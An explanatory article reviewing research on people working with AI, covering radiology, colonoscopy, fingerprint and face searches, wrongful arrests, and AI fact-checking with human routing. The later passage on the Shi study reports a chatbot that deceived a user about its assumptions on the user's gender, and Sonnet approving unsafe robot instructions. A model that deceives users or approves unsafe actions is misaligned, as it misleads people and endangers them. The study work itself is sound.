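Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also estimates 30%, based on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence, because 30% is well above the usual 10%, would raise the estimate to 62% if they gave the AI full weight. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues measured, the estimate rises to about 40%. In this case, giving the AI too little weight reduces the error.

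The second error, treating the AI as independent evidence, can even move a radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees an alarming shadow and the AI puts the risk at only 20%. That should be reassuring, because the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account. But a radiologist who compares 20% with the usual 10% will become more worried. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this error reverses the direction of the correct change in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, and the AI made those assessments worse.

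They then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. When a missed disease costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even when a miss is extremely costly, people should take part in only about half of the cases of cloudy lungs. This is routing by confidence, except that the person who receives a doubtful case usually doesn't see the AI's estimate. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who see the AI's estimate.

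Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, and the physician Eric Topol made a similar case for separate roles in a 2025 editorial, summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The two arguments share an author, so they are not independent evidence either.

### Why screening trials can still show gains

Agarwal and colleagues' finding does not contradict MASAI, because MASAI did more than show radiologists a score. It assigned a second reader to the women most likely to have cancer. For the 1% at highest risk, it also replaced radiologists' usual weighing of evidence with a rule to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Both measures could help even if radiologists did not correctly combine the score with their own opinion.

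PRAIM avoided much of the problem by not showing radiologists the AI's uncertain predictions, the kind that Agarwal and colleagues found did harm. Its warnings also marked a place on the image, so a radiologist could look there again and perhaps see a cancer they had overlooked. A probability alone doesn't show them where to look. However, marks can also lead radiologists to search the rest of the image less thoroughly.

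The tasks also differ. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had to give a probability for named diseases, so most of the difficulty lay in interpretation. In screening, a reader may miss a small cancer by never looking at it. Screening also gives radiologists less outside information, because most of the women have no symptoms and often have little history to add, which removes much of the advantage people had over the AI.

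How each study determined the correct answer may matter most. MASAI confirmed cancers by examining tissue, so the AI got credit for finding tumours that radiologists would have missed. Transpara had also been trained on biopsy results, including tumours that were visible on earlier mammograms but missed by radiologists. In the chest X-ray experiment, any AI finding that the five specialists had missed would have counted as an error. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the correct answer, but every version relied on radiologists' opinions. The AI in that experiment was also an academic model from 2019, and a better one might have helped more.

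### Detection after AI is switched off

MASAI and PRAIM could exaggerate the benefit of AI in another way. In both studies, the same radiologists read sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. If getting used to AI made them less careful when reading without it, the control groups would have had worse results than ordinary screening, making AI look better by comparison.

A study of colonoscopy suggests this can happen. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Current AI systems mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

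In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

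| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They call this deskilling, but reduced effort on the days without AI seems more plausible than a loss of skill, because doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to have lost a skill in three months. Reduced effort would also be easier to reverse.

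The last row of the table shows that detection with AI was also lower than it had been before AI arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. A lapse on the days without AI would not cause this, but a change in the patients could lower both figures. The patients did change after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that the researchers' adjustments did not capture.

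Other details also weaken the case. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if the high starting rates were partly luck. The rate fell by 15 points among the five female doctors and by 3 among the 14 male doctors, a gap with no obvious explanation. The study had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have been the most direct evidence of reduced effort. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

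Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. They also point out that the effect, if real, casts doubt on earlier colonoscopy trials. In the period after AI arrived, the detection rate was 25.3% with the system and 22.4% without it, but 25.3% was no improvement on the centres' rate before AI.

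## Fingerprint and face database searches

In a fingerprint search, the computer compares a mark from a crime scene with every print in a database of millions, scores each for similarity, and returns a ranked list of the most similar, usually 10 or 20. The examiner then decides whether any of these candidates left the mark. A radiologist who doubts the software can look at the rest of the mammogram, but the examiner can't look through the rest of the database. Face searches work in much the same way, starting from a picture such as a still from a security camera.

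Fingerprint and face database searches use flagged-only review, but the software flags people even when the culprit is not in the database. Baggage software can let a harmless bag through without an alarm, whereas a search set to return the top 20 candidates will always return 20 people, at least 19 of whom are innocent.

### Why bigger databases produce better lookalikes

Suppose one person in a million has a fingerprint similar enough to a particular mark to fool a careful examiner. In a local file of 10,000 innocent people, there is about a 1% chance that anyone has such a print. In a file of 1 million the chance is 63%, and in a file of 40 million we would expect about 40 such people. The search puts any such people at the top of its list.

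The same resemblance is therefore much weaker evidence after a search. If police suspect a man because his car was at the scene, and his print then turns out to be this similar to the mark, he is either the culprit or the victim of a one-in-a-million coincidence. If they found him by searching 40 million people, such a coincidence was almost certain to turn up. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, suggest that examiners may need a stricter standard of similarity after a search. They found no guidance on this from the profession's standards bodies or the dozens of laboratories they looked at.

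The best-known error of this kind came in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, report that a review identified causes including confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the two prints.

### People the search leaves out

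When the right person isn't on the list, the examiner can't tell why. The culprit may never have given fingerprints, or the prints may be in the database but ranked too low to make the list because the mark was smudged or the stored print was poor. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a benchmark in which a commercial program searched 1.6 million police photographs and put the right person in its top eight about 90% of the time. In the other 10% of searches, an examiner who saw only those eight candidates could not have found the right person.

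If a search finds no match, the Dutch national police, whose fingerprint system Riemen manages, have a second examiner mark up the print's features again and repeat the search. A third examiner may do the same. Each attempt can produce a different list of candidates, so a person the first search left out has another chance to appear.

### Fingerprint lists in a secretly changed order

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether a candidate's place on the list influences the examiner. Dror and Wertheim's 2011 report gives the full results.

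The participants were 23 working examiners, all qualified to testify in court. They received the lists as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers ran 160 marks of medium or low quality against a database of about 3,000 people. They made five versions of each list, one without the right print and the others with it at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. Different examiners received different versions for the same mark and had to judge every candidate as a match, a non-match or inconclusive. This produced 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved the right print.

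Examiners failed to identify the right print 27.4% of the time. They missed it in 26% of cases when it was at the very top of the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the very bottom. These differences were not statistically significant, so position had no clear overall effect on misses.

Examiners did spend significantly longer on the right print when it was first in the list than when it was anywhere else. They missed the right print more often when their comparisons were shorter, and when they were quick, they were more likely to miss a print lower down than one at the top. This suggests a low position can cause a miss by making the examiner hurry. But examiners chose how long to look, and some may have been quick because the print already seemed wrong to them, so the evidence is indirect.

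Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate on the list. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, probably by clicking the wrong button. That leaves 12 in 3,680 lists, or about one in 300. The rate could be higher in real casework, because a database of 3,000 people contains few good lookalikes.

It is less certain that the position caused these errors. The candidates near the top were also the ones the software rated most similar, and a good lookalike may fool an examiner wherever it appears. Dror and Wertheim answer that some false identifications occurred even when the right print was further down the same list. But an examiner who fails to recognise the right print can still mistake the best lookalike for a match. Their second experiment is somewhat better evidence, because they shuffled the candidates on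 some lists and false identifications still clustered near the top. However, there were only 31 false identifications, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

### Passport staff and lists of faces

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name. White and colleagues tested how well people use the results. Participants saw lists of eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, in a random position. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

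| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "none of them" every time would have scored 50%. The passport staff scored slightly lower because they picked an innocent face from the lists without a match more often than they found the right face in the lists that had one. They still did better than a random choice among the nine possible answers, which would have scored about 11%.

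Years of service made no difference to scores, which ranged from 20% to 85% among individual passport staff and specialists, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them. The specialists said "none of them" about as often as everyone else when the applicant was there, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong person. Because the study included only seven specialists, it can't show whether training, feedback or natural ability was responsible.

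Ageing was part of the difficulty, because an adult applicant's two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant, which White and colleagues attribute to the lookalikes. In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people chose from ten faces that did not come from a huge database, and the error rate was only 30%. Those photographs were taken on the same day, though, which may also have made the task easier.

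Participants were right more often about non-white applicants (52%) than white ones (48%), the reverse of the usual finding. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. White and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and they had not planned the comparison.

Real work is probably harder in one respect, because genuine matches are rare. By one estimate, about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Staff check about 60 lists a day, so they would see a genuine match at most about once every seven working days. People are likely to miss a larger share of matches when there are so few, as with weapons in baggage.

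### Scores and criminal records assigned at random

Face-search software often displays a score beside each candidate, and sometimes personal details. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether this information changes how people perceive the faces. They showed 149 online volunteers a security-camera picture of a real suspect and three candidates whom a search had supposedly found. The candidates were all presumably innocent and looked somewhat similar.

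In one task, the three candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military. The researchers assigned these scores and histories at random. Volunteers rated each face's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked the culprit or said it was none of the three.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those picking someone who picked this face |
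|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A high score made a face look more similar but did not make people more likely to pick it. A criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings, yet the candidate with the record received half of all identifications. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may be more persuasive than a number. But the faces in the score task were all white, those in the other task were all Black, and most of the volunteers were white, so the choice of faces may explain the difference instead.

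The candidate with a score of 98 also always came first, so his position may partly explain the higher ratings. Many volunteers were not paying close attention, and only 14% made fewer than two mistakes on six statements about what they had seen. This inattention may be why a quarter of those who picked someone chose a man with a perfect alibi.

The more worrying result may be that most participants accused one of the three innocent men, 74% in the score task and 57% in the other task. They were untrained volunteers, but Stewart and Kukucka point out that many real users have no training in comparing faces either.

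### Arrests of the wrong person

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom American police have arrested since 2019 because of a wrong face match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Fairly detailed accounts of the human check exist for two of these cases.

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives Robert Dillon's side of the first case. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. An officer photographed a screen showing the security footage, and a sergeant at another agency ran the poor-quality pictures through a face database used across Florida. The sergeant reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The 93% was a similarity score, not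 the probability that Dillon was the man.

The investigating officer compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage and told Dillon by phone that he was convinced. Another officer then showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager. She had been busy during the incident but knew the man as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The investigating officer also checked licence-plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county, but left this out of the warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

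The manager's choice was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be, because the search had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. Police choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the suspect, so an innocent lookalike will usually be the closest to what the witness remembers, even if the witness's memory is good. According to the complaint, more than half of the 15 cases involved line-ups like this.

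Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, became a suspect in a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after a neighbouring police force ran a face search. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective then compared the security video with her social media accounts and driving-licence photograph. Her lawyer told Fox News that the police did no other investigation before her arrest (*Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says*).

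Lipps spent more than five months in custody, although Fargo police say Tennessee first held her for a probation violation. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Fargo's police chief admitted his department had overlooked some steps. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that a unit commander must now approve and track each search.

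In both cases, people mostly repeated the comparison the software had already made. Looking at the face again can catch an obvious mistake, but a good lookalike will probably pass. Bank records, phone locations or a work timesheet are better checks because they don't depend on resemblance.

Courts are starting to require evidence beyond the match. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongful-arrest suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). A rule like that does not settle what counts as corroboration. According to the Dillon complaint, Detroit and Indiana go further and forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up.

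We can't estimate from these cases how often face searches lead to a wrongful arrest. We know about people who had an alibi, a persistent lawyer or a reporter's attention, and there may be many others who did not. There is also no count of all the arrests that followed a search. The Florida database alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and the complaint alleges that its operator does not audit accuracy. Even the known cases can be disputed. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition decided the arrest of Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail after an "85 percent match" and a photo line-up. Searches that miss a guilty person are even harder to find, because nobody sues over them.

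### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One remedy is to make examiners analyse the mark before they see any candidate. This resembles person-first review of medical images, except that the examiner can only record the mark's features, because there is no candidate yet to accept or reject. In the Dutch system, examiners colour-code each feature by their confidence in it, and the software locks this analysis before showing them a print. Any feature they notice only afterwards appears in blue, which makes it easier to spot an examiner who is finding features in a smudge because the candidate's print has them.

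There is experimental evidence of this problem. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to judge a mark suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a print from a different person. The experiment tested judgements of suitability, so it does not show how many false identifications an analysis-first rule would prevent.

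The case for hiding scores is weaker. In two further experiments, Dror and Wertheim changed the spread of the scores and found no overall effect on misses. Stewart and Kukucka's random scores changed people's ratings but not their choices. Neither study compared lists with scores to lists without them. Hiding the score might help more later in the process, when an investigator who knows little about face searches hears "93% match". A milder option would be to reveal the score after the examiner records a decision, and keep a record of any change.

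Shuffling the list has been only partly tested, with mixed results. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, shuffling raised the odds of missing the right print by nearly half, and in the third it made no difference. The examiners did not know the list was shuffled, so they may have kept giving the top candidates more attention. Examiners who were told that the order was random would have no reason to do this, but they would lose some useful information, because a good system usually puts the right print first. Dror and Wertheim thought it too early to recommend random order, and Gibb and Riemen say that the Dutch police are only considering shuffling and hiding scores.

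The last proposal is to add a second examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested whether outside information can sway someone checking another person's comparison. They found that it swayed laypeople and concluded that it can bias some specialists too. This supports hiding the first result from the second examiner, but it is hard to hide completely. In the Dutch procedure, later examiners don't see earlier opinions, but they receive the single print that the first examiner nominated, so they could easily guess that someone thought it matched.

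Checking only the matches also doesn't catch misses, which are much more common than false identifications. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study in which examiners missed 7.5% of true matches but made false identifications only 0.1% of the time. The Dutch practice of repeating unsuccessful searches gives examiners another chance to find missed matches. Examiners in the first Dror experiment missed 27.4% of the right prints. If three examiners each missed prints at that rate independently, all three would miss only about 2%. The real figure would be higher, because a badly smudged mark is hard for everyone.

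None of these studies measured whether a laboratory made fewer errors after adopting the remedy, partly because laboratories seldom know the right answer in real cases. Adding test items with known answers could help. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure how often reviewers miss them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime, so that the laboratory can count how often reviewers wrongly pick one.

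## Checking the facts in AI answers

Someone checking a chatbot's answer can search the web without the AI's help, whereas a fingerprint examiner can't look through the rest of the database. An AI can also do the web search first, propose a verdict and leave the final decision to a person. The designer of such a system has to decide which sentences need human review and how much of the AI's work the reviewer should see.

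*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both choices at Google DeepMind. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

### How the AI reached its verdict

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written out in full. Suppose a sentence calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. The checker splits it into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large share of what a person needs. It searches the web for each claim and picks out useful quotations, for example that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. Then it explains what the quotations imply and gives a verdict on each claim and on the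 whole sentence. A separate program rejects any output whose quotations don't match the search results word for word.

The checker could give different verdicts on the same sentence, and Jain and colleagues used this to measure its confidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 of the outputs passed the format check. The majority verdict among those became the AI's answer, and the share that agreed with it became the confidence score. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The score could not fall below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts.

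On these sentences, the score was a fairly good guide, as the AI was right more often when its runs agreed more. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Without its help, 475 people recruited online were individually right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%. The scoring slightly understated people's accuracy because it counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, but replacing the AI with people would still clearly have lowered accuracy.

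On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed, with the majority of people correct on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. This was also better than the people alone, so routing by confidence achieved complementarity.

The gain amounts to about 30 sentences. It depended on the confidence score picking out the sentences where the AI was weak, and on people finding those sentences easier than the AI did. If the doubtful sentences had been just as hard for people, sending them for human review would have taken time without improving the results.

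Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the finding does not depend on using exactly 0.62.

### Ten ways to show the AI's work

The next experiments tested whether the AI could help people judge the doubtful sentences. This was far from certain, because unaided people already judged them better than the AI did. Ten separate groups of about 72 people rated sentences under different conditions.

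One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and another saw those plus the quotations the AI selected as evidence. Six groups saw combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, from the verdict alone to everything. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it wasn't.

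The table shows three of the ten conditions. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing people evidence without a verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but it led people to accept many of the AI's mistakes. A verdict shown with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

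Neither search results alone nor the debate made a significant difference. People may have ignored them. The debate contained twice as much text as any other display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The fall in accuracy when people saw reasoning and wrong verdicts was too large to be plausibly due to chance. The overall gain from quoted evidence was the only significant improvement in nine comparisons with the unaided group, and one modest result can appear by chance among that many.

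People over-relied on the assistant even though the tutorial and a notice above its output warned that it made mistakes. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed it when it was wrong. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus seemed to raise unaided people's accuracy from 61% to 67%. With a bonus on offer, quoted evidence no longer gave a significant advantage, perhaps because motivated people were already finding good sources themselves.

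### Evidence in place of a verdict

A person who searches for the facts behind a sentence also picks up search cues, such as which sources disagree and which part of the sentence nobody has confirmed. An AI verdict hides most of these cues, but quotations restore some of them. In the strawberry example, one of the AI's quotations puts the vitamin C content at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, but its reasoning relied on a different source that said 58.8 mg. Someone reading the quotations could notice this conflict and look further, whereas the verdict alone would give them no reason to.

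Quotations can show only part of what a search would reveal, because the AI chose both the queries and the passages. If it never searched for an important part of a claim, the passages may look convincing but leave that part unchecked. The full search results contain more cues, but people who saw only these results took the longest of any group and did no better than people without help. The useful part of the AI's work seems to be selecting the relevant passages.

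Another possible reason evidence did no harm is that the AI may have found good evidence and then misinterpreted it. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, so people who saw only the evidence may still have been getting sound material. The experiment does not show how they would cope with misleading quotations.

Evidence didn't save time either. Every form of assistance made people slower than working unaided, so its value lies in better rulings.

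### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues combined evidence with majority voting in another round, in which 264 people used search results and quotations to rate the doubtful sentences. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. The table gives approximate error counts, calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI alone | Unaided people decide the doubtful sentences | People with evidence decide the doubtful sentences |
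|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 280 doubtful sentences | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| Errors on the other 1,638 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Overall accuracy | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

By the last column, about three-quarters of the remaining errors are on sentences that no person checked. Better assistance for reviewers can't reduce those errors, because they come from letting the AI decide whenever it is confident. That would be too risky in work where a single confident mistake could do serious damage.

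The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be entirely due to the evidence. The round with the higher figure was open to people who had taken part before, so some participants had already practised the task.

Practice can improve people's accuracy. In a later wave, unaided people were individually right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the doubtful sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and showing them evidence brought no real improvement, at 90.5%. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

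So routing stayed useful as people improved, but assistance did not. An employer who tested a display on new staff and then kept it could make experienced staff worse at the task. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target for this reason, and the AI will keep changing too.

### Testing the idea on other tasks

Rishub Jain then led two studies of whether these results held for other kinds of questions. The earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), used 1,886 questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive chatbot. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and about 420 people answered without its help.

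On the questions used to test routing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of people 49.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Routing helped little because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not show which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

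Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from questions where the AI was already right. Where it was wrong, people improved by about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. The assistance helped people agree with correct answers, but it did not clearly help them catch wrong ones, which is a reviewer's main job.

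### How much people and AI could gain from each other

The larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), shows more clearly what an ideal combination could achieve. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included web research, cultural knowledge, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, and judging whether an AI assistant was deceiving someone.

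The most common answer among three unaided people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The two sets of mistakes overlapped only partly.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the AI would be right on every item that at least one of them got right:

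ideal accuracy = share the AI gets right + share only people get right = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

A real system has to guess whether to use the people's answer or the AI's. Choosing the people's answer corrects an error on an item in the 12.7% but creates one on an item in the 15.5%, so the system improves on the AI only if it corrects more errors than it creates. Combining two equally accurate judges who always make the same mistakes would bring no gain, so accuracy alone doesn't show who would make a good reviewer.

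By this measure, pairing an AI with people was more useful than pairing it with another AI. On the items set aside for testing, an ideal choice between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78–79% for an ideal choice between either model and the people. The people were less accurate than both models, but each model shared fewer mistakes with them than with the other model.

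### Assistance that spread the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason and no confidence score. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people became more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong.

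| | Unaided people | People with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong (list of answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

This loss matters more than the small change in the average. If people can correct only 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, the ideal accuracy falls from 78.0% to about 72%. The list of answers therefore removed nearly half of the accuracy people could have added, and no later routing rule could recover it.

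Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons probably persuaded them.

In one case, a user asked a chatbot which statistic about eating disorders applied to them. The chatbot chose one that assumed the user was a man, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked unaided called this deceptive. Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's list, which included an argument that the chatbot was truthful, changed to the wrong answer.

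Gemini filled in 96% of the answers on the cultural knowledge task, even though splitting the task into smaller questions was meant to keep people involved. People mostly reviewed its work, and accepting a pre-filled answer takes less effort than correcting it.

Shi and colleagues did not establish that people were randomly assigned to the conditions, so some of the difference may come from who took part. But a weaker group should have done worse on all the items. These groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following the AI.

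### Why routing gained so little

Routing also brought no average gain in accuracy when Shi and colleagues tested it on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

This comparison is demanding because the better judge varied from task to task, and a real organisation might not know which one to use. One rule did slightly better than using Sonnet for everything, raising accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%. For each item, it used either the three people's judgment or Sonnet's, depending on whether the people agreed with each other more than five answers from Sonnet did. Always choosing the right side would have gained about 12 points.

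Some of the contrast with the Google DeepMind study comes from the confidence scores. Jain and colleagues used a checker trained for a single task, with 50 runs per sentence and a cut-off chosen for that task. Shi and colleagues used general-purpose models, at most five answers per item, and rules fitted across many tasks at once. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

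Disagreement among Sonnet's five answers also meant different things in different tasks, so a single cut-off can't suit them all. On cultural questions, it meant that people were more likely than Sonnet to be right. On logic and language puzzles, it was a sign that people would struggle too.

Some wrong answers showed no sign of doubt. On the household-robot task, Sonnet repeatedly approved unsafe instructions in all five of its answers. The rule that compared agreement kept Sonnet's verdict in 39 cases where people would have corrected it. With Gemini, a rule based on a confidence cut-off sent only 54 of 3,163 items to people, so it could make little difference either way.

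Results were better on the task most like fact-checking, which was answering questions that required web research. Combining Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy on these questions from 81.2% to about 86%. There was no such gain with Gemini, which scored 89.2% by itself. Routing can probably help with factual questions, but that depends on the model, and there is little reason to expect the same gain in other kinds of work.

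The results on assistance conflict less than they first appear to. Both methods that Shi and colleagues tested showed people answers from the AI, and showing verdicts with reasons had also caused over-reliance at Google DeepMind. The assistants could not search the web, although the AI answers used for comparison on the research questions came from models that could. On those questions, the list of answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. Neither method offered quotations without a verdict, so quoted evidence remains untested on the wider set of tasks. Shi and colleagues call it a promising place to start.

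### Measuring where people beat the AI

Testing every mix of automation and review would take an enormous number of experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a shortcut in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026) and test it on fact-checking. Two of these economists also worked on the chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists did not gain from AI.

The method needs one curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that it is true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide where V(x) is higher than that, and the AI should decide where it is lower.

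To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, all based on Wikipedia. People saw the probability GPT-4o gave without web access, and could search for themselves. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often the statements were true.

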